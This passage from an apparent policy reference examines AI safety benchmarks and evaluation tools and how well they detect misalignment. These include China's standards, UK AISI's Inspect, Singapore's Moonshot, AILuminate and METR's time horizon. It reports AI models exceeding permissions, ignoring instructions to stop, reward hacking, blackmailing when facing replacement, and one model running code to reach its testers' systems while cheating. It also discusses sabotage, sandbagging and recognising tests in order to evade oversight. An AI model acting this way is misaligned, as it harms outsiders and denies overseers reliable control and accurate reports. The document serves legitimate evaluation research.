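A second part of the Chinese government is building its own safety benchmark for generative AI. On 13 July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology leads, invited companies and experts to help create it. The centre argued that existing frameworks couldn't meet complex governance needs and that industry needed a standardised testing platform to support compliance.

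Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the benchmark will cover six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Automated tools will feed models many unusual inputs under human oversight. The aims include reducing hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks.

The benchmark will also cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654. The centre helped draft that standard, so it has probably reused the list. If so, "value alignment" may mean that a model's answers fit approved values, and a high score would be weak evidence of whether the model deceives its users. The benchmark could still improve on the present system by giving every company the same questions on a common platform.

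The latest public news of the project seems to be the July announcement, made while the centre was still recruiting. Chen reports that the notice appeared on a Monday and applications were due the next day. Anyone who hadn't already heard about the project had little chance of joining. Büthe and Mattli found the same advantage of early information in international committees.

### The World Internet Conference report

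In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual event hosted by the Chinese government, published a report on the risks of advanced AI and countries' readiness for them. The report grades governments' arrangements for testing AI, and foreign use of a country's tests counts towards the top grade, which makes the report a useful example of competition over whose tests become the default.

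Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, sort risks into five areas:

- misuse and crime, such as fraud and cyberattacks
- information integrity, such as deepfakes
- critical systems, such as failures of AI in hospitals or power networks
- social cognition and structure, including effects on jobs and education
- catastrophic and existential risks, including loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities

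They consider the first three areas the most pressing because harm is already common there. They treat catastrophic risk as potentially severe but poorly understood, with evidence mainly from capability evaluations and expert judgement. But they cite the incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models affected real systems, and they note that nobody has a rigorous scientific guarantee that superintelligence would remain controllable. They advise testing for dangerous capabilities before release, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the means to shut a system down. They also want work that could lead towards superintelligence to proceed cautiously until developers have shown that it is adequately safe and controllable.

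The report also cites a benchmark relevant to misalignment, ForesightSafety Bench, from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, where Zeng works. In simulated computer systems and long tasks, some models exceeded their permissions or ignored human instructions to stop. Chinese researchers can therefore already test for some of the behaviour described in Framework 3.0, although GB/T 45654 doesn't require providers to use such a test.

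The preparedness assessment covers 24 countries, including China, the United States, India and Ethiopia. It grades each country from S (the highest) to D on 22 indicators, each based on several yes-or-no facts, 130 in all. It doesn't combine the grades into national scores and warns against reading them as a ranking.

One indicator grades countries on safety benchmarks and datasets. To earn an S, a country must publish both a benchmark and a dataset, maintain them, and either take part in international testing or run an official platform. Foreign institutions must also have used one of its benchmarks or datasets to evaluate models, as shown in the documents that foreign developers publish with their models. Without this foreign use, a country can get no more than an A, even if its tests are excellent.

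Foreign use is reasonable evidence of quality, because a developer is unlikely to bother with a useless test. But counting it also rewards popularity, and a flawed benchmark can become popular, as RealToxicityPrompts did. The rule gives governments only a modest reason to promote their tests abroad, because the headline results count S and A grades together as "relatively stable arrangements".

On those results, testing is a weak point in most of the 24 countries.

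| Capacity | Share of countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Writing and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Independent verification | More than 40% |
| Red teaming and tests of whole systems | Fewer than 40% |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | About one-quarter |
| Controls on deployment | About one-fifth |

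The choice of indicators affects which countries look well prepared. China gets credit for requiring companies to register AI systems before deployment and for its laws on labelling synthetic content. An American federal review that developers can decline would earn less. But some indicators, such as membership of the network of government AI institutes, favour China's rivals, because China hasn't joined. The scoring uses only public evidence, so a country that tests models in secret may also look weaker than it is.

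The writing group came entirely from Chinese universities and institutes and the conference itself, so Chinese researchers graded their own country. The wider group included people from outside China. Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the three leaders, is at the University of Cambridge. The other foreign contributors and members include Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton, two people from the safety group SaferAI, a representative of the French GPAI Policy Lab, and staff of Smart Africa and the British standards body BSI. They supplied content or comments, which may have improved the treatment of catastrophic risk. Being listed doesn't mean they endorse every indicator, and the report states that it doesn't represent the position of any individual, institution or country.

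### Promotion abroad and evidence of uptake

China promotes its approach through existing and new organisations. In its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, the government called for more work on AI standards through the ITU, ISO and IEC, where Chinese companies and experts are already active.

The main new body is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Qiao and colleagues report that in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai. Its stated purposes include beneficial, safe and fair AI development. TC260 gives it a role in aligning countries' governance rules and technical standards, so it could eventually promote shared tests. Geopolitechs expected it to replace the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's main vehicle for international work on AI safety. That association had tried to build links with foreign safety institutes, but AI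 Safety in China raised questions about its domestic mandate and ability to test models.

These efforts have won diplomatic support, but there is little evidence that anyone outside China has adopted the tests. A country can join an organisation without using any Chinese benchmark. Leading an ISO project is also weak evidence of adoption, and the scope of Part 8 is evidence against it, because that scope excludes the fixed quantities that GB/T 45654 relies on. No foreign regulator seems to have required the Chinese standard yet, and no foreign developer seems to have reported results on it for customers outside China, either of which would be stronger evidence.

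The standard may have more influence through Chinese models than through adoption by other governments. The 90% rule applies to a model's direct output, so a provider can't pass by adding a keyword filter afterwards and has to train the model to give acceptable answers. If the provider then releases the same model for anyone to download, a company in Brazil or Kenya that builds a product on it inherits that training, including its treatment of political subjects, even if the company has never heard of GB/T 45654. The company can retrain the model, but many users will leave it as released.

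### Inclusion and political control

Many countries have no institute that can test an advanced model, and existing methods come mostly from richer countries. The Chinese case for inclusive standards starts from this problem. Qiao and colleagues recommend cheap public tools in local languages, regional training and benchmarks that several countries develop together. They also want different governance systems to coexist and gradually move towards recognising one another's results. Automated grading was weak in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in the Network's joint exercises, which supports part of this argument. GB/T 45654 has a requirement worth copying, that question banks cover every language a service supports.

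Critics reply that the Chinese definition of safety includes protecting the government from criticism. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that standards the CAC released in March 2025 write the Communist Party's existing control of information into AI. A companion standard on training data supports this reading. CSET's translation of the draft, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, says in a note that "safety" there includes censoring content that criticises Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light.

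The text of GB/T 45654 largely supports the critics on the first group of risks. "Harming the national image" could cover accurate reporting, and another entry covers any other content that Chinese law prohibits. The standard also requires a minimum number of test questions for each of these risks that is more than twice the minimum for each copyright or privacy risk. The criticism applies much less to the other groups, since a regulator in Paris or Nairobi would also worry about discrimination and leaked personal data. A foreign government could borrow the sampling rules and write its own list of risks. Adapting Framework 3.0 would be harder for a government that wanted to stay neutral between the great powers, because the framework lists the use of export controls to cut off AI supplies as a safety risk.

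China Media Project objects on different grounds, arguing that outsiders should judge China by measurable safety rather than by the number of its rules. It says China trails the United States on basic protection against misuse, even though the United States has far less regulation, and that open models are especially hard to safeguard. Measurable safety is a fair standard, but the comparison has to account for missing filters, as do American tests of Chinese models.

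Political controls could also make it harder to establish a shared test for deception. Suppose a model has learned from its training data that an official account of a historical event omits important facts, yet presents that account to a user as complete. The answer could pass under GB/T 45654 but fail a test for deception. Because the developer intended the answer but the user didn't, people who agree about what the model did could still disagree about whether it was misaligned.

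## Free software and public benchmarks that spread by use

Some evaluation methods spread through use, without a law, a standards committee or a diplomatic campaign behind them. Testing teams download free software such as Inspect, the framework that AISI released in May 2024, because it saves months of work. They repeat measures of AI progress such as METR's "time horizon" because everyone in the field already knows them.

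### How a test in Inspect works

UK AISI's *Inspect* divides a test, called a task, into three parts. The dataset holds the test items, usually prompts paired with ideal answers. The solver produces the model's answer, either with a single call to the model or with an agent that uses tools over many steps. The scorer grades the result, for example by looking for an exact piece of text or by asking a language model to judge. Inspect also logs what the model did on each item, so the tester can read it later.

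For a capture-the-flag test, the dataset would contain break-in challenges, the solver would be an agent with a command line inside an isolated practice system, and the scorer would check for the hidden flag. This takes about a dozen lines of code. An example in the documentation gives the agent three attempts and stops it after 30 messages, and anyone who copies the example also gets those limits.

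One of Inspect's standard scorers uses the model under test to grade its own answers unless the tester names a different grader. This hardly matters when someone is trying out the software, but it would be a serious flaw in a test for honesty, because a model that gave misleading answers would also grade them. The documentation explains the setting and how to change it, but a beginner in a hurry could miss it.

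### Why evaluators switched to it

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had its own framework and had run tens of thousands of test items on it. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists the drawbacks the organisation expected from switching to Inspect: weeks of work moving old tests, new bugs, and loss of control over the design. Apollo switched anyway after a three-month trial, because it expected Inspect to add features that would have taken its own staff months to build, and because sharing tests with partners who used other software had been painful.

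Apollo publicly called Inspect a "Schelling point", a game theory term for an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Apollo also expected the benefits to compound as more developers joined. Arthur's model of increasing returns assumes that adopters reason as Apollo did.

METR also switched to Inspect, replacing software it had built in 2023. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* quotes a METR staff member who calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. AISI also says that other government institutions, which it does not name, use Inspect and that more than 240 people have contributed to the code. British, American and Singaporean teams used Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot to run their first joint test. UK AISI's list of outside packages for Inspect includes Anthropic's Petri, a framework for testing ideas about a model's alignment. The OECD,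 an organisation of mostly rich countries, includes the software in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, in an entry titled *Inspect*.

This is good evidence that Inspect is the default among specialist evaluators, but much weaker evidence that it is the default among developers, because AISI doesn't say how many of them use it. Apollo's switch also shows that a testing team can leave a framework it has invested heavily in. Because Inspect's code is open, its users could keep maintaining it if AISI stopped.

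### Whether the software changes the result

METR's move allowed a direct comparison that the Network's joint test did not. METR (2026) ran the same tasks on five models in both frameworks. Two older models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in METR's own software, probably because its prompts and tools suited them. The task length at which o3 succeeded half the time was 94 minutes in METR's software and 78 minutes in Inspect. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 122 minutes in METR's software and 164 minutes in Inspect, though the uncertainty was large. When METR ran three models on a revised set of tasks, the two frameworks gave very similar results.

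Changing the tasks had a larger effect. METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks at the same time, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% while its estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes most of the overall change to the new tasks and random variation. This suggests that the choice of tests affects the results more than the software that runs them, though the evidence comes from one organisation's mostly technical tasks.

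Inspect is therefore fairly neutral. Testers can write their own solvers and scorers and connect agents made by other companies. But its structure favours tests that end with a grade for each item, so it is poorly suited to laboratory trials with human volunteers and well suited to simulations, such as an office in which an agent has an opportunity to lie. Petri can generate such simulations automatically, and Souly and colleagues built their test for sabotage of safety research on Petri. Another package, AISI's Control Arena, supports experiments on monitoring and restraining AI systems.

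### What the ready-made tests measure

The collection of tests supplied with Inspect is less neutral than the framework itself, because it determines which tests a newcomer can run in an afternoon. A mid-2026 version of the catalogue, UK AISI's *Evals*, has 222 entries. Of these, 72 are listed under coding, 14 under cybersecurity and 21 under "safeguards", which mostly covers how models handle harmful requests and attacks. Only six are listed under "scheming", the category closest to misalignment. These counts are approximate because some benchmarks appear more than once.

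Four of the six scheming tests measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. Two tests in other categories measure dishonesty and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

| Test | What it measures | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Misalignment | Whether a model facing replacement acts unethically, for instance by blackmailing someone | Propensity |
| InstrumentalEval | Signs of power-seeking, self-preservation or strategic deception | Propensity |
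| MASK | Whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie | Propensity |
| Sycophancy Eval | Whether a model panders to its user | Propensity |
| Google DeepMind's stealth tests | Ability to get around oversight | Capability |
| Google DeepMind's self-reasoning tests | Ability to reason about its own environment | Capability |
| Google DeepMind's self-proliferation tests | Ability to do things such as install a model or operate a digital wallet | Capability |
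| SAD | Knowledge of itself and its circumstances | Capability |

Together these make up less than 4% of the entries, and the four propensity tests make up less than 2%. A broader count would include a few others, such as PersistBench, which partly measures sycophancy based on what a model remembers about a user. No entry's description mentions sandbagging or sabotage of a user's work.

Outside contributors supplied many of the tests, and researchers have published far more benchmarks for coding than for deception, so the small share doesn't show that AISI neglects misalignment. One good deception test would be enough if everyone ran it. But a new evaluator who picks ten tests from this collection without a particular risk in mind will probably end up with a report on capabilities.

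Since 8 May 2026, people adding a new test to the collection have kept the code in their own repository and submitted a short file that points to it. According to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, the earlier, thorough quality checks had created too much work for contributors. The new checks are fairly minimal, and most inform users of problems without blocking a test. This makes it easier to list a new test for sabotage, for example, but a listing is now weaker evidence that a test works.

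UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (November 2026) names Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, as the collection's maintainer. The maintainers are considering minimum standards for listed tests. These standards could affect what newcomers measure, because the Network's guidance directs newcomers to the benchmarks that come with Inspect and Moonshot.

### Singapore's Moonshot

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which the country's media and technology regulator set up, released Moonshot in 2024. Its structure is similar to Inspect's. A "recipe" combines a dataset with a way of scoring the answers, and a "cookbook" groups several recipes so a tester can run them together. Moonshot also has built-in tools for red teaming and a web interface, so a bank's compliance officer could use it without writing code, while Inspect mainly suits people who program.

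This makes the supplied tests more influential in Moonshot than in Inspect. A researcher who dislikes Inspect's collection can write another test in a day or two, but the compliance officer will probably choose a cookbook from Moonshot's list. Singapore's Starter Kit for testing AI applications, which companies can run through Moonshot, concentrates on hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to hostile prompts. These are sensible priorities for a customer-service chatbot, but the tests would not reveal whether an agent hides its mistakes from the person it works for.

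### Many safety benchmarks, few in common use

Publishing a safety benchmark does little to make developers use it. Stanford University's HELM Safety project reported in 2024 that researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but developers had used only 12 of them on leading models by March 2024. Some of the other 90 may have been poor or redundant. Still, the count suggests that developers had many tests to choose from at the time but little agreement on which to run.

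HELM Safety tried to create that agreement by running five existing benchmarks on 24 models under the same conditions. One of its six risk categories was deception, which here meant helping a user deceive other people. The benchmarks checked how models answered harmful requests, whether they showed social bias and whether they refused harmless questions, but none gave a model its own reason to lie.

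Later surveys suggest that agreement on safety tests came slowly, and they show that capability benchmarks became defaults first. Stanford's AI Index, an annual review of the field, found in 2024 that leading developers largely shared the same general capability tests but used different benchmarks for responsible AI. The 2025 edition reported that the lack of standardisation persisted, but named HELM Safety as one of the projects starting to fill the gap. Both editions predate today's models, so they can't show which safety tests developers report now.

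### AILuminate and its twelve hazards

MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its MLPerf tests of AI hardware speed, wants AILuminate to become the shared safety benchmark that the field has lacked. Membership fees from companies that sell AI, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, help fund the consortium's work, including AILuminate, but academics and civil-society groups also helped design the benchmark.

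Version 1.0, released in December 2024, tests chatbots for 12 hazards in three groups:

- **Physical harm:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm.
- **Other harm to people or society:** non-violent crimes, intellectual property violations, defamation, hate and privacy violations.
- **Harm that depends on the context:** sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as health, law, money or elections.

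The benchmark has about 24,000 English prompts. Half form a practice set, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for official tests. Each test is one message and one reply. A group of language models judges whether the reply breaks the rules for the hazard being tested.

A system's grade depends mostly on how it compares with a reference result that MLCommons obtained from freely available models.

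| Grade | Share of replies that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference share |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference share |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference share |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference share |

Suppose the reference share is 2%. A chatbot that breaks the rules on 108 of 12,000 hidden prompts, or 0.9%, would be graded "very good". It would need fewer than 12 such replies to be graded "excellent". None of the first systems MLCommons tested reached that grade.

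Unlike most benchmarks, the scale gives buyers a judgement of whether a score is good. But every grade except the top one is relative to a reference model. If MLCommons adopts a safer reference model, the same chatbot could drop from "very good" to "good" without any change in its behaviour.

The hazard list includes none of the four kinds of misaligned behaviour described at the start of this reference (deceiving users, sabotaging tasks, sandbagging and exceeding permissions). The specialised advice category comes closest, since a confident false claim about a medicine could break its rules. But the grader would treat that claim the same way whether the model was mistaken or hiding something. A test with one message and one reply also can't show what an agent does over several hours. In October 2025 MLCommons released an early version of a jailbreak benchmark, which makes the test harder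 to pass but doesn't add a check for misalignment.

AILuminate could also influence formal standards. MLCommons is a liaison member of SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI. It developed AILuminate with help from the AI Verify Foundation, and Singapore proposed Part 8 of the committee's testing series, on benchmarks for chatbots. These connections make it plausible that Part 8 will resemble AILuminate. If it did, AILuminate's hazard list, which MLCommons can now revise by itself, would become much harder to change.

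### METR's time horizon, a default by citation

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. Researchers, journalists and forecasters cited it so often that it became a common way to describe AI progress, although no official body required it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) mentions a commentator who called METR's graph "the most important chart in the world".

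A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation estimates it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then has an AI agent try each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

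P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>),

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With an invented horizon of two hours and β = 1, the model would succeed on 50% of two-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 30 minutes. AISI's time horizons for cyber tasks use the 80% level, so readers shouldn't compare them directly with METR's 50% figures.

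METR first found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. With the revised tasks, it found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days (a little over four months) since 2023.

People often misread the measure. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans about two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish these tasks much faster. It also doesn't mean that AI can do any two-hour job, because METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In January, one of the measure's main developers wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. Epoch AI points out that the horizon can vary by many orders of magnitude between kinds of task. For example, AI can quickly find a fact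 in texts that would take most people days to read.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on METR's graph therefore don't represent equal gains in ability.

ErnestScribbler found that if the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, each model's horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by no more than 10% in any version of the analysis, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single model's figure. Consistent with this, METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

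METR has also been running out of hard tasks. In January its collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of them. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented a new version in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

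METR has changed its tasks, its software and part of its statistics, but people still describe progress in the same unit. This supports the earlier prediction that a way of measuring can outlast any particular set of questions.

The time horizon measures capability, because METR tries to get the best performance it can from each model. The runs behind it also contain some misaligned behaviour that the time horizon doesn't convey. Reviewers check the runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and rescore them where necessary. If METR published the rate of reward hacking with every estimate, everyone who already follows the graph would also see a measure of each model's propensity to cheat, though the rate would depend partly on how easy each task was to exploit.

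## Which misalignment risks the default tests can detect

A default evaluation method can miss a misalignment risk in three ways:

- The risk taxonomy may omit the risk, so nobody looks for it. GB/T 45654, the Chinese standard for chatbots, leaves out deception in this way.
- The taxonomy may name the risk without supplying a test. The EU's Code of Practice does this with loss of control.
- A test may exist but measure something else. In Stanford's HELM Safety project, "deception" meant helping a user deceive other people. A model could refuse every such request and still lie to its own user about a failed task.

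Anyone who reads a list of risks can notice that one is missing and suggest adding it, but developing a missing test takes research. A test that measures the wrong thing can do more harm than either gap, because people may stop looking for a risk after seeing a reassuring score.

### Coverage of four misaligned behaviours

The table shows whether ten of the methods described so far cover the four kinds of misaligned behaviour introduced at the start. "Named" means the document mentions the behaviour as a risk, "tested" means the method includes a test for it, and "absent" means neither.

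| Method | Deception | Sabotage | Deliberate underperformance | Exceeding permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119 series (published scopes) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| The Network's July 2026 guidance | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| US classified cyber benchmark (public information) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| EU Code of Practice | Named | Named broadly | Named | Named broadly |
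| China's GB/T 45654 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Named | Absent | Named | Named |
| Tests supplied with Inspect | Tested | Absent | Absent | Ability only |
| Singapore's Starter Kit, run through Moonshot | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| AILuminate | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| METR's time horizon | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Some of these entries required judgement. The Code doesn't list sabotage or exceeding permissions in those words, but both fall under "misalignment with human intent". Framework 3.0 concerns models that deceive evaluators, which is narrower than deceiving users. The Network's row reflects the fact that the Network excludes propensity evaluations. Inspect's collection includes tests of whether a model can get around oversight, but these don't show whether it would.

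Even with generous scoring, 31 of the 40 cells are marked "absent" and only one is marked "tested". That cell depends on a few of the tests in Inspect's large catalogue.

Researchers can already test for more risks than the table suggests. AISI has a test for whether models sabotage safety research, and ForesightSafety Bench, from Beijing, checks whether agents exceed their permissions. But most of the defaults lack a rule or habit that would lead an ordinary tester to use such tests.

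Testers sometimes find misaligned behaviour while testing for something else, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected outsiders in nine of the 43 runs of a capture-the-flag task with internet access. AISI describes another case, in which a faulty setup had made a cyber task impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, but the score alone would have shown an ordinary failure.

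That attempt set off a security alert. Sabotage is harder to catch this way because a flaw that a model plants in a program on purpose can look exactly like a mistake. To find it, testers usually have to set up tasks where the difference will show.

### What public benchmark questions cover

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how well the questions in well-known benchmarks cover the risks named in the EU's Code. They looked up which benchmarks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported in their public documentation. They chose five that might be relevant to the Code's lists of capabilities and propensities, and added Humanity's Last Exam as a newer test. They left out coding and mathematics benchmarks.

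The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, too many to sort by hand. The researchers labelled 597 themselves, compared three language models' labels with their own, and used the most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the whole collection. A question could count towards several entries.

| Entry in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
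| Misalignment with human intent or values | 813 |
| Power-seeking or harmful resistance | 15 |
| Self-reasoning | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues assign the last seven entries to loss of control, which gives that risk 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total. Even this small share overstates how well the tests cover the risk, because most of the 813 questions on misalignment come from philosophy exams in MMLU and test knowledge of ethical theories. A model could answer them correctly and still lie. Without those 813 questions, 31 remain, or about one in 6,300 of all the questions.

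The 88% of questions classified under harmful manipulation include every question on hallucination and bias, and only 642 concern a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary MMLU exam questions, where any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. A developer could cite the 88% figure in good faith without having tested whether its model can manipulate anybody.

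The exact counts for rare entries are less certain than they look. If 100 of the questions concerned evading oversight, a random sample of 597 would have about a three-in-four chance of containing none of them. Good agreement with human labels on such a sample is therefore weak evidence that Gemini identifies rare subjects well. The main finding still holds, because even several hundred missed questions would be a tiny share of the total.

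Google DeepMind's tests of stealth and self-proliferation, which now come with Inspect, measure some of these abilities, so the conclusion that the field has no established way to detect them goes too far. Prandi and colleagues also acknowledge that companies commission confidential tests from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. The zeros are partly a result of the format, because a written question with one correct answer can't show whether an agent would switch off its monitoring. The study is strong evidence that a company can't meet the Code by reporting familiar benchmarks, but weaker evidence about what companies test in private.

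### What the scores measure

A benchmark can be about the right subject and still have poor construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They recorded how each benchmark defined its subject, chose its tasks, scored answers and supported its claims.

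About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. About 53% of the papers gave evidence of construct validity, and just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

About 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, and these often tested contested concepts such as "harmlessness". One team might define harmlessness as refusing dangerous requests, and another as never acting against the user. Both could publish a harmlessness score, but only the second team's score would be relevant to sabotage.

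The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out most recent work by government institutes and companies. The reviewers also had to make difficult judgements. When two of them read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

#### Eight benchmarks and three factors

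Statistics can also show what a group of benchmarks measures in practice. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 192 models answered 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Two of the four researchers work at AISI, which published the study in August.

The capability formula given earlier, σ(a(θ − b)), comes from item response theory. Here "passing" a question means giving the answer the benchmark rewards, such as a refusal. The researchers fitted the formula to each benchmark separately, so each model received up to eight ability estimates. They then checked which estimates were correlated across the 134 models with complete results.

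If the eight benchmarks all measured one quality called safety, a single underlying factor would explain most of the differences between models. One factor explained 47% of them, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers settled on three:

- **Refusal strictness** is how readily a model declines requests. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.
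- **Truthfulness** mainly reflects TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and Do-Not-Answer, a set of risky requests. It was almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- **Contextual harm** links AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, with a benchmark of health questions. It overlaps considerably with refusal strictness.

None of these factors measures any of the four misaligned behaviours. Truthfulness comes closest, but a model that lies only to hide its own failed work could answer every question in TruthfulQA correctly.

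Running more of these benchmarks adds little coverage. Three tests of 25 questions each, less than 2% of the full suite, rank the models in nearly the same order as the full suite does on each factor (correlations of 0.83 to 0.94). Averaging the benchmarks can also mislead, because several of them reward refusal, so a model can raise its average by refusing indiscriminately, even though this makes it less useful.

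The factor names are the researchers' interpretation, and the data don't clearly show whether there are two factors or three. Even a single benchmark may measure several things at once. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the four HELM Safety datasets that might measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Three were saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%.

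On the fourth, HarmBench, 81 models had an average pass rate of 67%. Three separate abilities predicted their answers much better than a single one did: one for direct requests, one for requests set in a longer scenario, and one for requests for copyrighted text. Two models with the same HarmBench score may therefore be weak on different kinds of request. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treated HarmBench as measuring one ability, but they used different models and a smaller set of questions, which may explain part of the disagreement.

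#### Safety scores and general ability

An older worry is that safety scores rise only because models get better at everything. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with general capabilities across dozens of models and found that scores on many of the benchmarks correlated closely with both capability and training computation. A developer could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing".

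Later results are more mixed. *PropensityBench* found little link between capability and safe behaviour. In the item response study, refusal strictness and truthfulness were barely correlated, so general ability probably doesn't strongly raise both. Neither study repeats the 2024 analysis on current models, and the correlation found then may still hold for particular benchmarks. A company that advertises a better safety score should therefore show that greater capability alone would not have produced it.

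### A model that sabotages 2% of its opportunities

Suppose a company's coding agent sabotages 2% of the tasks where it has the chance, for example by planting a flaw in software that monitors other AI systems. If it gets 1,000 such tasks a month, it will sabotage about 20.

A refusal benchmark cannot detect sabotage, however many questions it has, because none of them gives the agent any work to sabotage. An agent that would sabotage its work could still refuse every harmful request and get a perfect score.

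A suitable test gives the agent realistic tasks with opportunities for sabotage and checks the work afterwards. If the agent sabotages 2% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs contain no sabotage is 0.98<sup>n</sup>. A test would therefore miss the behaviour about 13% of the time with 100 runs and about 0.2% of the time with 300.

These figures assume that the grader catches every act of sabotage and that the agent behaves in the test as it does at work. The next table relaxes both assumptions.

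| Situation | Chance that 100 runs miss it | Chance that 300 runs miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The test works perfectly | 13% | 0.2% |
| The grader catches half of the sabotage | 37% | 5% |
| The agent recognises 80% of the runs as tests and behaves well in them | 67% | 30% |
| Both problems occur | 82% | 55% |
| The agent recognises every run and behaves well | 100% | 100% |

More runs can compensate for a poor grader, but they are useless against an agent that always recognises the test.

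The runs also have to cover different situations. Suppose the agent always sabotages in 2% of situations and never in the others. A tester who builds ten scenarios and repeats each one 30 times has 300 runs but only ten chances to find such a situation, and will miss the behaviour about 82% of the time. Building 300 different scenarios takes far more work than repeating ten, and a report that gives only the total number of runs doesn't show which the tester did.

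False alarms are a problem too. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of honest runs, a test of 300 runs will produce about three false alarms alongside six real cases, so someone has to read the flagged transcripts, as AISI's team did in its sabotage study.

Finding no sabotage in a test limits how high the rate of sabotage is likely to be, but doesn't rule it out. If 300 independent runs show no sabotage and the test works perfectly, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on what the agent does, and it may be far too high for an agent that guards a power grid.

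### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behavior. To measure it, *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify each as test or real use.

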